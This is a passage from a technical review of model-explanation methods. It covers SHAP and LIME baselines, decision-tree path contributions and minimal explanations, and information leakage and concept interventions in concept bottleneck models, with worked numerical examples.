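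Whether the baseline matters depends on the type of input. The researchers standardised numerical inputs, which gives each an average of zero, so the two definitions agree for those inputs in linear and logistic regression. They replaced each categorical input with one column per category, set to 1 for the case's own category and 0 for the others. The average of each column is the share of cases in that category, which is above zero if any case belongs to it, so the baseline matters for categorical inputs.

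An invented loan model with two yes-or-no inputs shows how much difference this makes. Ninety percent of applicants are existing customers and half own a home. The two customer columns have weights of +0.8 and −0.8, and the two home columns have weights of +0.5 and −0.5. The applicant is an existing customer who owns a home.

| Column | Weight × value | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customer | 0.80 | 0.08 |
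| Not a customer | 0 | 0.08 |
| Owns a home | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Does not own a home | 0 | 0.25 |

Both columns are exact, and each adds up to the applicant's score when the right constant is included. But their rank correlation is −0.24, so a perfect SHAP calculation would fail the test badly. Being an existing customer has the largest weight but barely distinguishes this applicant from the average one. The zero baseline describes an impossible applicant, who is neither a customer nor a non-customer.

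In naive Bayes, the baseline can matter even when inputs are standardised. Suppose a fifth of cases belong to class A, where an input averages 1.6, and the rest belong to class B, where it averages −0.4. If the variance is 0.36 in both classes, the true contribution by the researchers' definition is 5.56 times the input's value, minus 3.33. When the input equals its overall average of zero, its contribution is therefore −3.33 by that definition but zero according to SHAP.

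The published results partly fit this account. The next table shows the average logistic regression figures separately for datasets with and without categorical inputs.

| Datasets | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 6 with numerical inputs only | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 14 with categorical inputs | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Rahnama and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they converted more and more of 40 numerical inputs to categories, and every method became less accurate, even on linear regression. So much of SHAP's apparent failure on logistic regression seems likely to come from the choice of baseline. This is an inference, because nobody has rerun the experiment with matching baselines and the datasets also differ in other ways.

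Some of the results count against this explanation. Rescaling numerical inputs to run from 0 to 1 gives them nonzero averages, which should have lowered SHAP's correlation further, but it rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.24. LIME does not measure from the average, yet its correlation fell just as far on datasets with categories. However, LIME can report a coefficient for a category that the case does not belong to, where the test's true contribution is zero, so it may have a similar mismatch. On the datasets without categories, SHAP should have scored close to 1, but it scored 0.68.

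### Sampling error, ranks and an unexplained gap

Sampling error explains less of SHAP's remaining error than one might expect. Kernel SHAP fits a linear regression to the expected scores of the sampled sets. In an additive model, each expected score is exactly the baseline plus the contributions of the known inputs, so the regression fits perfectly once it has enough different sets. Rahnama and colleagues were surprised to find that SHAP's accuracy on linear regression was the same at every sample size, which is consistent with this perfect fit.

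Some error can remain. If the reference cases that stand in for the dataset average 0.1 for an input instead of zero, that input's contribution will be off by a tenth of its weight. Kernel SHAP can also use a penalty that removes inputs with small contributions. This might help explain the correlation of 0.22 on an email spam dataset with 58 inputs, but it is unlikely to explain the 0.46 on a dataset of breast cancer surgery patients, which has only three inputs and so eight sets of inputs to consider.

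Rank correlation can make small errors look large. If the true contributions are 2.00, 0.02 and 0.01, and an explanation gives 2.00, 0.01 and 0.02, it assigns nearly all the credit correctly but has a rank correlation of only 0.5. Rahnama and colleagues acknowledge that unimportant inputs can distort the measure, but prefer it because people usually see inputs in order of importance. The choice of measure affects which method appears best. For logistic regression, LIME scores highest on rank correlation, permutation on cosine similarity (which compares the proportions of the contributions) and SHAP on a measure based on distance.

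None of this explains a discrepancy in the permutation results. In a linear model, replacing an input with every other case's value changes the output, on average, by the negative of the input's weight times its difference from the mean. This is the SHAP contribution with its sign reversed, and the researchers compared absolute values. With the same reference cases, the two methods should get identical scores on every linear and logistic regression. But on an earthquake dataset with three inputs, SHAP scored 0.845 and permutation scored −0.105.

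A separate check in the same study replaces the highest-ranked inputs with a baseline value and measures how much the output changes, then does the same for the lowest-ranked. On a dataset about a robot arm, SHAP and permutation got the same results on both parts, as they would if they had ranked the inputs identically. Yet on that dataset SHAP's accuracy score was 0.915 and permutation's was 0.995. Different reference data or an error in the code could produce this gap, but the definitions of the methods could not.

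The figures also changed a lot between versions. In the 2021 preprint, which uses the same 20 classification datasets, the averages for logistic regression are 0.497 for LIME and 0.396 for SHAP, roughly double the later values. On the Titanic passenger data, LIME's average fell from 0.779 in the preprint to −0.017 in the later version. Both versions find that accuracy varies widely between datasets, but the size of the failure is much less certain, and the experiment is weak evidence that SHAP misreports logistic regressions.

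### A test that corrects for the baseline

Carmichael and Scheirer also compare explanations with the true contributions of additive models, but they first add each input's average contribution back to its SHAP value. If a model has interaction terms, they compare the total credit for each group of inputs that interact. They measure error by cosine distance, which is 0 if two lists of contributions are proportional, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are opposites. The table shows the results for additive models with smooth curves. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between inputs, as observational SHAP does. The researchers ran it only on data without categorical inputs.

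| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Reoffending in Florida | 0.781 | 0.000 | – |
| Home equity loans | 0.949 | 0.003 | – |

SHAP is almost perfect when the baselines match, even on data with categories. Adding the true averages makes the lists somewhat more alike, but the theorem predicts an error this small. Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR did worse than ordinary SHAP. Bordt and von Luxburg's example of two correlated inputs suggests that this happens because a method that accounts for correlations moves credit between inputs.

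LIME's large errors are also partly a baseline problem. The researchers calculate LIME's contribution for an input as its slope times the input's value. If a shape function is the straight line 2 + 3x, LIME can find the slope of 3 exactly and still be wrong by 2 at every point, because the 2 ends up in the constant. LIME did better on additive neural networks trained on the same three datasets, with distances between 0.06 and 0.19. But in the Boston network, it found roughly the average contribution of an input based on the Black share of the local population and completely missed how that contribution changed with the input's value.

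Carmichael and Scheirer also found that an explanation whose contributions add up to nearly the right output can still credit the wrong inputs.

### From simple models to complex ones

People usually run LIME or SHAP because a model is too complex to read, so success on simple models may not mean much. Rahnama (2023) raises this objection in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* against tests of this kind, including Rahnama's own, but still prefers them to the alternatives. One alternative is to blank out the part of a photograph that an explanation marks as important and see whether the network still recognises a bird. If it does, the explanation may be wrong, or the network may be behaving oddly on a picture unlike any in its training data. With a transparent model, the researcher can compare the explanation with the model's own terms and tell whether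 the explanation is wrong.

Rahnama and colleagues argue that a method that fails on simple models is very unlikely to succeed on complex ones. That is reasonable if the method really failed, but mismatched baselines would also produce a low score. A pass is even less informative for SHAP, because the theorem guarantees it on additive models. That guarantee doesn't hold when inputs interact, as they usually do in complex models. In tests on 2,000 artificial formulas, Carmichael and Scheirer found that the explanations became less accurate as interactions grew in number and size.

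*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) tests SHAP and LIME on models that apply a different simple rule in each region of the input space. In one model, the score is x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is zero or negative, and x₃ + x₄ when x₆ is positive. All inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so correlation cannot cause any misplaced credit. When x₆ is negative and x₁ to x₄ are 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.3, and the exact SHAP breakdown is as follows.

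| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Switch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.150 | +0.075 | +0.225 | +0.200 | −0.350 | 0.300 |

SHAP gives more credit to the two inputs that play no part in this score than to the two that produce it. When SHAP reveals x₃ before the switch, its calculation still includes cases where the switch is positive. Amoukou and Brunel prove that this happens across a broad class of piecewise linear models and report that LIME also has trouble identifying the active inputs.

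In the experiment, they counted how many of the active inputs each method ranked at the top, leaving out the switch. SHAP found 41 percent and LIME 53 percent, while guessing among the other five inputs would find 40 percent. The figure for SHAP looks too low. In this model, an active input gets three quarters of its value as credit and an inactive one gets a quarter, so exact SHAP values should find about 80 percent. SHAP does misplace some credit, but that should not lower its score to the level of guessing.

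Their own method, R-LOCO, found 97 percent. It groups cases in which leaving out each input has a similar effect on prediction error, and gives each case the average effect for its group. These averages measure how much accuracy is lost without each input, so they do not add up to the score.

Amoukou and Brunel hold that a sound explanation of one prediction should give no credit to inputs that neither affect it nor correlate with inputs that do. That is the right standard for someone correcting a single entry. Correcting x₃ from 0.9 to 0 changes its SHAP contribution from 0.225 to zero but leaves the score at 0.3. Correcting the switch to a positive value raises the score to 1.7, all of which comes from x₃ and x₄. SHAP credits those two inputs because of their effect when the switch is positive, but its breakdown doesn't show this.

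## Decision trees and the contributions read off a path

Amoukou and Brunel's test model had one switch, an input that determined which of the others mattered. A decision tree consists entirely of switches. It applies one test to a case, and the result determines the next test, until the case reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. People usually explain the prediction either by listing the conditions that the case met on its path from the root to the leaf, or by converting the path into a contribution for each input.

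### The path as an explanation

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, reproduce a small published tree that predicts whether someone will reoffend. It applies up to four tests in this order:

| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| More than three earlier crimes? | Will reoffend | Next test |
| Aged 26 or over? | Will not reoffend | Next test |
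| Any juvenile crimes? | Will reoffend | Next test |
| Two or three earlier crimes? | Will reoffend | Will not reoffend |

A 25-year-old with two earlier crimes and no juvenile ones goes through all four tests, and the tree predicts reoffending. If the same person were 26, the path would end at the second test and the tree would predict no reoffending. The explanation would then leave out the juvenile record and the second test of earlier crimes. Someone who had seen only the first path would know that being under 26 was one of its conditions, but not what the tree predicts for older people or which other inputs it uses for them.

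A path determines the prediction for everyone who meets all of its conditions, not only the person whose decision it explains. This makes it informative in Günther and colleagues' sense, even for a reader who knows nothing else about the tree.

### From a path to contributions

To convert a path into contributions, software calculates the average prediction for the training cases that reach each node. It then follows the case being explained down its path and credits each change in the average to the input used for that split. The contributions add up to the prediction minus the average at the root. If a model has many trees, the software adds or averages the contributions across them.

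Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Unpack Local Model Interpretation for GBDT*, adapted this procedure to boosted trees that detect fraud in Alipay payments. These trees store scores only at their leaves, so the researchers worked up from the leaves, giving each node the average score of the two nodes directly below it. In one tree, two neighbouring leaves have scores of 0.085 and 0.069, so the node above them gets 0.077. If a payment ends at the first leaf, the contribution of the input tested at that node rises by 0.008, the difference between the leaf's score and the node's.

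That average treats both branches as equally common. If nine in ten training cases went to the first leaf, a weighted average would be 0.083, and the same step would add only about 0.002. Fang and colleagues found that the weighted version agreed better than the unweighted one with a separate measure of how well each input predicts fraud. For one payment, the breakdown missed two inputs that fraud experts considered high-risk, mainly because the trees seldom split on them.

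### The rule "A and B"

The order of the tests affects the contributions even when it doesn't change the predictions. Suppose a model outputs 1 if A and B are both true and 0 otherwise, and the four combinations are equally likely, so the average output is 0.25. (The model that added 1 for patients with both fever and confusion has the same form.) If both inputs are true and the tree splits on A first, the average rises to 0.5 after the first split and to 1 after the second.

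| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Path, splitting on A first | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Path, splitting on B first | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| SHAP | +0.375 | +0.375 |

The two trees compute the same function, yet in each one the input tested second gets twice as much credit as the input tested first. SHAP averages the credit over the two orders. None of the three breakdowns shows the effect of correcting an input, since changing either input to false lowers the output by 1.

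When both inputs are false, the two trees' lists of conditions also differ. One tree's whole explanation is "A is false", and the other's is "B is false". Changing only the input named in the explanation to true would leave the output at 0, because the other input would still be false.

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) show that path contributions are biased towards inputs near the leaves. If the rule required five such inputs to be true instead of two, the first input on the path would get 0.03 and the last 0.5, while SHAP would give each 0.19. Training software usually splits on the most useful input first, so path contributions tend to undervalue the inputs that matter most.

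An input's path contribution can even fall when its influence on the model grows. In an example from Lundberg and colleagues, one model gives a score of 80 to patients with both fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. A second model adds 10 to that score for any patient with a cough. The first model's tree splits on fever first, and the second's splits on cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, cough's path contribution falls from 40 to 25, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35. Lundberg and colleagues prove that the two methods agree in one idealised case, an infinite collection of fully grown random trees with yes-or-no inputs, where every order of splitting on the inputs occurs equally often.

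They also asked 33 people to divide "sickness scores" from four small trees among three symptoms. In one tree, fever and cough add 2 points each, and having both adds another 6. SHAP splits the resulting 10 points evenly, giving each symptom 5. Across 12 such cases, SHAP values almost exactly matched the participants' consensus, while path contributions differed from it in several. This supports SHAP as an intuitive way to share out credit, but it doesn't show that people could use the shares to predict another patient's score. In this tree, a patient with only a cough would score 2, not 5.

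### Order in other models

In any model with interactions, the contributions credited to the inputs can depend on the order in which they are considered. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, examine Break Down, a method that fixes a case's inputs one at a time and credits each with the change in the average prediction. They trained a random forest on data about Titanic passengers and explained its prediction for a two-year-old boy in second class. The forest predicted a 96 percent chance of survival for him, compared with an average of 41 percent. The table shows the contributions in percentage points.

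| Order | Male | Second class | Aged two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, class, age | −19 | −7 | +81 |
| Sex, age, class | −19 | +48 | +27 |
| SHAP (average of all orders) | −9 | +24 | +41 |

The second-class ticket counts slightly against the boy if it comes before his age and strongly in his favour if it comes after. Most second-class passengers were adults, but the forest predicts a much better chance of survival for second-class children than for children in general.

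Gosiewska and Biecek's method, iBreakDown, searches for such pairs and gives each a joint contribution. For this boy, age and class together get +53.5 points. Because the contributions must add up to the same total, being male gets about +2 points, compared with −19 in both earlier orders. The joint contribution removes the contradiction about his ticket, but the contribution of his sex still depends on its place in the order.

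To see how common interactions are, Gosiewska and Biecek ran iBreakDown on 5,600 predictions from 28 datasets, with four models per dataset. They report interactions in about 71 percent of the explanations, but their results tables list at least one in only about 36 percent. That 36 percent includes 205 of the 1,400 explanations of boosted trees with one split each, which are additive models. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute the interactions in these 205 explanations to correlated inputs, but explaining probabilities instead of log-odds could also be responsible.

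### Conditions that the decision does not need

The 25-year-old's path in the reoffending tree includes "no juvenile crimes", but the decision does not depend on that condition. The tree predicts reoffending for anyone of that age with two earlier crimes, regardless of their juvenile record. Izza and colleagues call such a condition redundant. A path contribution would still assign it a negative value, because meeting the condition rules out a group for whom the tree always predicts reoffending.

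Izza and colleagues look for a minimal explanation, a set of conditions that guarantees the prediction but would not if any one of them were missing. In one of their examples, software designed to find small, accurate trees produced a tree that classifies tic-tac-toe positions. One path has five conditions: x holds the bottom-right and top-right corners, but not the centre or the other two corners. The first two conditions alone guarantee the prediction.

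To find them, Izza and colleagues compare the path with every path that leads to the opposite prediction. There are three of these. The first differs from it only on the bottom-right corner, the second only on the top-right, and the third on both the top-left and top-right. Keeping the bottom-right and top-right conditions is therefore enough to exclude all three. The calculation takes negligible time even on large trees.

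Both explanations are true of the model, but the full path covers one of the 32 possible combinations of these five squares, while the shorter explanation covers eight. The shorter one also shows that correcting any of the other three squares would not change the prediction, which a reader could not learn from the full path.

Redundant conditions are common. Izza and colleagues found them in 55 to 75 percent of paths in published trees produced by methods that search for optimal sparse trees. In some trees trained on more complex datasets, redundant inputs outnumbered necessary ones by more than seven to one. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) had already reported redundant conditions in irreducible trees.

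Better training cannot always remove redundant conditions from a path. Suppose the correct rule is "at least one of m inputs is true". Izza and colleagues prove that any tree that represents this rule exactly has a path with m conditions, in which the first m − 1 inputs are false and the last is true. The last condition is sufficient by itself, but the tree cannot reach it on this path without testing the others.

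A decision can also have more than one minimal explanation. In the tic-tac-toe example, if x holds all four corners but not the centre, the two left-hand corners guarantee the prediction, and so do the two right-hand ones. The tree's path tests only the left-hand pair. A reader who learned that the left-hand corners were sufficient could wrongly conclude that the prediction would change if x did not hold one of them.

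### SHAP and irrelevant inputs

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) use minimal explanations to criticise SHAP. They call an input irrelevant to a decision if it appears in no minimal explanation of that decision. Their example model outputs 1 if input 1 is off and exactly one of inputs 2, 3 and 4 is on. They explain the output of 0 when all four inputs are off. The average output is 0.1875 if all combinations are equally likely. The table also gives the path contributions for a tree that tests the inputs in numerical order.

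| Input | Path contribution | SHAP | Output if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1875 | +0.1719 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.1250 | −0.1198 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.1198 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.5000 | −0.1198 | 1 |

SHAP gives the largest contribution to the only irrelevant input. The path contributions are flawed in a different way, because three interchangeable inputs receive a positive amount, zero and a negative amount.

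Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 62 percent of the functions, SHAP ranks an irrelevant input above a relevant one in at least one case. This happens in about 10 percent of all cases, and an irrelevant input ranks first in 0.16 percent. These percentages don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice, because the functions people train are not a random sample of all possible ones.

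In the example, input 1 has a positive contribution and the others have negative ones. Marques-Silva and Huang argue that this difference in sign does not resolve the problem, because input 1 plays no part in producing or changing the output. They also find functions in which an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one with the same sign. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misranking can occur with any number of yes-or-no inputs, so the problem is not limited to simple examples. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, extend the criticism to other kinds of inputs and to models with more than two classes. They also show that reversing a decision by changing as few inputs as possible never involves changing an irrelevant one.

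Other researchers have responded by proposing different measures. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) cites several, including one based on indices of voting power. The critics no longer want to abandon Shapley values. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, propose a new definition of SHAP scores meant to avoid these faults.

The criticism is convincing for anyone who uses SHAP to decide which entry to correct, but weaker for anyone who uses it as a guide to the rest of the model. In the example, the output can be 1 only when input 1 is off, which is an important part of the model's overall logic. The minimal explanation, that inputs 2, 3 and 4 are off, omits this. SHAP's +0.1719 at least indicates that input 1 matters somewhere in the model, but not where.

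### Combining many explanations

Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that a single SHAP breakdown mixes an input's own effect with its interactions with other inputs. To address this, they explain every case in a dataset and look for patterns. Listing paths would be impractical for their mortality model, which has 6,765 trees.

The TreeExplainer software calculates exact SHAP values for trees. When a split uses a known input, it follows the case's own branch; otherwise it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases in each. It avoids repeating this for every set of known inputs by tracking what proportion of the sets reaches each leaf. Estimating the interactions in the researchers' kidney data by sampling would have taken more than three years of processor time.

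TreeExplainer's default averages remove the effect of test order only when the inputs are independent. Suppose A and B are each true in half of all cases, but both are true in 40 percent. For a case where both are true, TreeExplainer assigns 0.45 to A and 0.15 to B in the tree that splits on A first, and the reverse in the other tree. An alternative setting, which ignores the correlation, assigns 0.30 to each input in both trees.

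Lundberg and colleagues applied TreeExplainer to boosted trees trained on three medical datasets.

| Dataset | Cases | Inputs | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health survey from the 1970s | 14,407 people | 79 | Risk of death over 20 years |
| Chronic kidney disease | 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients | 333 | Kidney failure within four years |
| Hospital procedures | 147,000 procedures | 2,185 | Length of the procedure |

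One plot of the mortality data used a dot for each input's contribution to each person's predicted risk. Blood protein had little effect on average but greatly raised the predicted risk of a few people, which a ranking by average importance would hide. A second plot showed that a systolic blood pressure of 180 added between 0.2 and 0.6 to the log-hazard. Most of this variation came from age: high pressure added more risk for younger people, as in the New Zealand heart-risk equation. Someone who saw only their own contribution of 0.6 would not know that another person with the same reading got 0.2.

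The researchers also separated interactions between pairs of inputs from the inputs' own effects. Being male always raised the predicted risk of death, but the difference between the sexes peaked at about age 60. In the kidney model, a high white blood cell count added more risk when blood urea nitrogen, a marker of poor kidney function, was also high. Grouping people by their breakdowns revealed further patterns, such as a high-risk group of young people with signs of inflammation.

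These summaries are much more informative than any single breakdown, but they cover only the cases in the data, so they would not have shown the fault in the pneumonia model's heart rate curve. The method also separates interactions only into pairs. If an effect depends on three inputs at once, the method spreads it over the three pairs, and a reader cannot tell it apart from three pairwise interactions.

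### Finding a fault in a model in use

TreeExplainer can also divide a model's error among its inputs. To test this, Lundberg and colleagues trained the procedure model on one year of hospital data and ran it on the next three years. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The overall error did not visibly change, because those rooms handled only a small fraction of the procedures. But the chart for room 6 shifted clearly at the time of the swap. The room 6 input had reduced the model's error until then, and it increased the error afterwards.

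The charts also revealed two problems that the researchers had not introduced. At one hospital, a broken link in the records system had left the type of anaesthesia blank for some procedures. A second chart showed that the input for a heart-rhythm procedure gradually became less useful and eventually increased the error. The researchers found that new catheters and staffing changes had made the procedure much shorter.

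This is stronger evidence than the plots of risk, because the researchers knew about one fault in advance and traced the other two to changes at the hospitals. But they knew to look at room 6, and someone searching for an unknown fault would have up to 2,185 charts to check. The method also requires the true outcomes. These are available as soon as a procedure ends, but for the mortality model they can take 20 years.

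Even with the outcomes, these charts reveal only faults that make predictions less accurate. The asthma fault made the pneumonia model more accurate on past patients, so a chart of its error would have shown asthma as a helpful input.

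## Correcting a concept in a concept bottleneck model

The models so far take inputs that a person can read, such as an age or a number of enquiries. A photograph is input as hundreds of thousands of numbers for the colours of its pixels. A breakdown that credited each pixel could be exact but useless to someone who wanted to correct a mistake. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed the concept bottleneck model to address this problem. It is a neural network that first predicts concepts people can name, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then computes its output from those predictions.

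The network has two parts. The concept encoder reads the image and gives each concept a value, usually between 0 and 1. The label predictor turns these values into an output, such as the bird's species. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes three ways to train them. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels and receives the encoder's values only once the model is in use. In sequential training, it learns from the values of an encoder that is already trained. In joint training, both parts learn together, so the encoder can shift a concept's value if that improves the final output.

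### What a correction changes

The label predictor is often a single linear layer, which gives each possible output a score:

score = constant + w₁ × concept 1 + w₂ × concept 2 + …

The score splits into one contribution per concept, as in any linear model. This breakdown is exact, but it covers only the step from concepts to score, not how the encoder computed a value of 0.6 for black wings from the pixels.

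To make a correction, which papers on these models call an intervention, someone who can see the bird replaces the predicted value with the true one, and the label predictor recomputes its output. The score changes by the weight times the size of the correction, as it does when someone corrects an input to a regression. The encoder does not run again, so every other concept keeps its predicted value, which can leave contradictions such as a bird with wings of two colours. Researchers therefore often correct related concepts together. The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), a common test for these models, contains photographs of 200 species. One widely used version has 112 concepts in 28 groups, such as wing colour and size.

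### A value that carries more than its name

Suppose an invented model reads knee X-rays and decides which patients to refer to a surgeon. A referral is right only if the X-ray shows both bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The hospital labelled its training images for bone spurs but not for narrowing, so "bone spurs" is the model's only concept. After joint training, the encoder gives it a value of 0.9 if both signs are present, 0.6 if there are spurs without narrowing, and 0.1 if there are no spurs. The label predictor computes

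score = −7.5 + 10 × bone spurs

and refers the patient if the score is above zero, which happens when the value is above 0.75.

| X-ray shows | Predicted value | Score | Decision | Corrected value | New score | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurs and narrowing | 0.9 | +1.5 | Refer | 1 | +2.5 | Refer |
| Spurs only | 0.6 | −1.5 | Do not refer | 1 | +2.5 | Refer (wrong) |
| No spurs | 0.1 | −6.5 | Do not refer | 0 | −7.5 | Do not refer |

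The model's decisions are right for every patient until someone corrects a concept value. The concept values are also right when rounded to 0 or 1, so separate accuracy tests of the concepts and the decisions would show no errors.

The breakdown for the patient with spurs only, measured from zero, consists of the constant of −7.5 and a contribution of +6.0 from bone spurs, which add up to the model's score. It also correctly gives the effect of the correction, since raising the bone spur value by 0.4 raises the score by exactly 4. But when a radiologist confirms the spurs, a right decision becomes a wrong one. In this model, 0.6 means "spurs without narrowing", and the correction erases the information about narrowing. The breakdown lists only bone spurs as a contribution, although the absence of narrowing decided the case.

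The extra information in the value is leakage. Researchers define it with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the task if its predicted value tells more about the right output than its true label does:

I(predicted concept; output) > I(true concept; output)

If the four combinations of spurs and narrowing are equally common, there are 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether to refer a patient. Knowing whether the patient has spurs removes 0.31 bits, but knowing the model's value for spurs removes all 0.81, so that value leaks the other 0.50 bits. A predicted value can also leak information about other concepts.

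### From the 2021 papers to side channels

Two workshop papers drew attention to the problem in 2021. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, to show that a model can predict a concept accurately while relying on irrelevant features. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous concept values can also carry information about other concepts or the final output, as 0.6 and 0.9 do in the X-ray model.

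Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, add that Margeloiu's group found extra information mainly under joint and sequential training. With independent training, the wrong referral would indeed not be a surprise, because a label predictor trained only on the true labels, 0 and 1, could not have learned to treat 0.6 and 0.9 differently. But with only one concept as input, it would have to refer either everyone with spurs or nobody, and it would be wrong about a quarter of patients either way.

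Later designs added a separate path for the missing information. A hybrid model, for example, has a side channel, a set of unlabelled values that the label predictor receives along with the concepts. Correcting a concept does not change these values. The side channel improves accuracy, but Galliamov and colleagues object that side channels can make corrections less effective and that nobody can interpret the information they carry.

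Besides missing concepts, leakage can come from weak training on the concept labels or a label predictor of the wrong form, according to a 2025 analysis by Enrico Parisini and colleagues cited in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026). For example, a linear layer cannot represent an effect that levels off at high values of a concept, so joint training may distort the concept's values to compensate.

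### The case for leakage

Most of this research treats leakage as a defect to remove, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that useful models often need it. Labelling concepts is expensive, and nobody can list in advance everything that a future task will require. Software that finds concepts automatically doesn't solve this, because models built on its concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Incomplete concept sets are therefore normal, and a model without leakage cannot make up for what they omit.

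Limiting leakage can greatly reduce accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained model, which has very little leakage, identified 47.6 percent of the birds correctly, while a hybrid model with 500 unlabelled values in its side channel identified 73.3 percent.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the usual objection that leakage can make corrections unreliable, and shows several leaky models that gain nothing from corrections when concepts are missing. But other leaky models gain at least as much as the independent one. Espinosa Zarlenga attributes the difference to training and proposes adding an endpoint penalty, which is the model's error on the final output when every concept is set to its true value. With this penalty, the large hybrid model went from gaining almost nothing from corrections to benefiting strongly,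 and it kept its accuracy.

The penalty even worked on a network that had never learned to predict concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 of its internal values and overwrote them with the true concept labels when calculating the penalty. After training, correcting those values improved the network's accuracy. The values also tracked the concepts without corrections, with an average AUC of 0.81. Espinosa Zarlenga's hypothesis, which fits the experiment well, is that training favours simple solutions. If the true label for black wings always arrives in the same place, using it there is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

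Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the objection that leakage makes models uninterpretable can't be tested until someone defines interpretability. The hybrid model does well on the measures that researchers already use. Its average AUC for predicting concepts was 0.937, compared with 0.939 for the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the models' five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid model shared 4.3 of them with the independent model. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, while a hybrid model without the penalty shared 2.0 with the independent model.

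Finally, Espinosa Zarlenga points out that experts often give partial explanations too. If the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage can explain no more than a leaky one and is much less accurate, so there is little reason to choose it. Espinosa Zarlenga takes seriously the worry that leaky models learn shortcuts, such as recognising a bird by its background, but regards this as a problem with neural networks in general.

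The accuracy argument is strong. The comparison of weights is less convincing, because it covers only the five largest and leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones. The unlabelled values also have no fixed range, so a small weight can still produce a large contribution. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that after several corrections the hybrid model is more accurate than the independent model with every concept corrected, so it must be using information outside the 22 concepts. A complete breakdown of one of its predictions would have 522 rows, 500 of them unnamed.

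A model without leakage can also explain more than a leaky one. Suppose the hospital replaced its X-ray model with one that refers everyone with bone spurs. The new model would make more mistakes, but a patient who learned that spurs led to the referral could tell what the model would decide for anyone else with spurs. The leaky model's breakdown doesn't allow that inference. This is a reason to prefer the cruder model when trying to work out how the model treats other patients, though someone who wants the best decision for one patient should prefer the leaky model.

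### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga does not defend all leakage, only a kind that the paper calls benign. It has to meet two conditions. Sufficiency means that the leaked information R contains everything the image X reveals about the output Y that the true concepts C leave out:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation means that the information a concept provides about the output is in the part of the model that a correction overwrites, which Espinosa Zarlenga writes as C̄ᵢ for concept i:

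I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here Ĉ₋ᵢ stands for the model's representations of the other concepts and C₋ᵢ for their true labels.

The X-ray model would meet the first condition if it had a side channel that was 1 for a narrowed joint and 0 otherwise. The value for bone spurs would then only need to represent spurs. If the label predictor referred patients only when both values were high, correcting the spur value would no longer erase the information about narrowing. The localisation formula would still not hold exactly, because spurs provide more information about the right decision once narrowing is known (0.50 bits instead of 0.31).

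Without a side channel, correcting concepts can erase the information that made a model accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga found this on a dataset of animal photographs, using only 9 of its 85 concepts. Jointly trained models without a side channel were at first more accurate than independently trained ones, but they lost accuracy as concepts were corrected, even when training included the endpoint penalty.

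Espinosa Zarlenga describes the two conditions as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be both accurate and correctable, because the result of a correction also depends on how the label predictor uses the values it receives.

### How a true correction can do harm

Espinosa Zarlenga later co-authored a paper that shows how much can still go wrong. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, study what happens when people correct only some of a model's concepts. A model may have hundreds, and nobody is likely to check them all. For any set of concepts S, they define intervention harm as

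harm(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss before any correction

The loss measures the error in the final output, and the side channel stays fixed. A positive result means the corrections made predictions worse on average. Verghese and colleagues call this endpoint harm if S includes every concept and partial harm if it includes only some. Because the definition uses averages, a set of corrections can count as safe even if it makes some individual predictions much worse.

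They prove that a model can satisfy localisation exactly, and sufficiency arbitrarily closely, while the harm from correcting it is arbitrarily large. The proof constructs a small model, which can be illustrated with the X-ray signs. The output is now a severity score, with 1 point for bone spurs and 3 for narrowing. The encoder is wrong about spurs in 5 percent of X-rays. The side channel is 1 if the predicted value for spurs differs from the true value for narrowing, and 0 if they match. The label predictor compares the side channel with the predicted value for spurs to determine whether the joint is narrowed.

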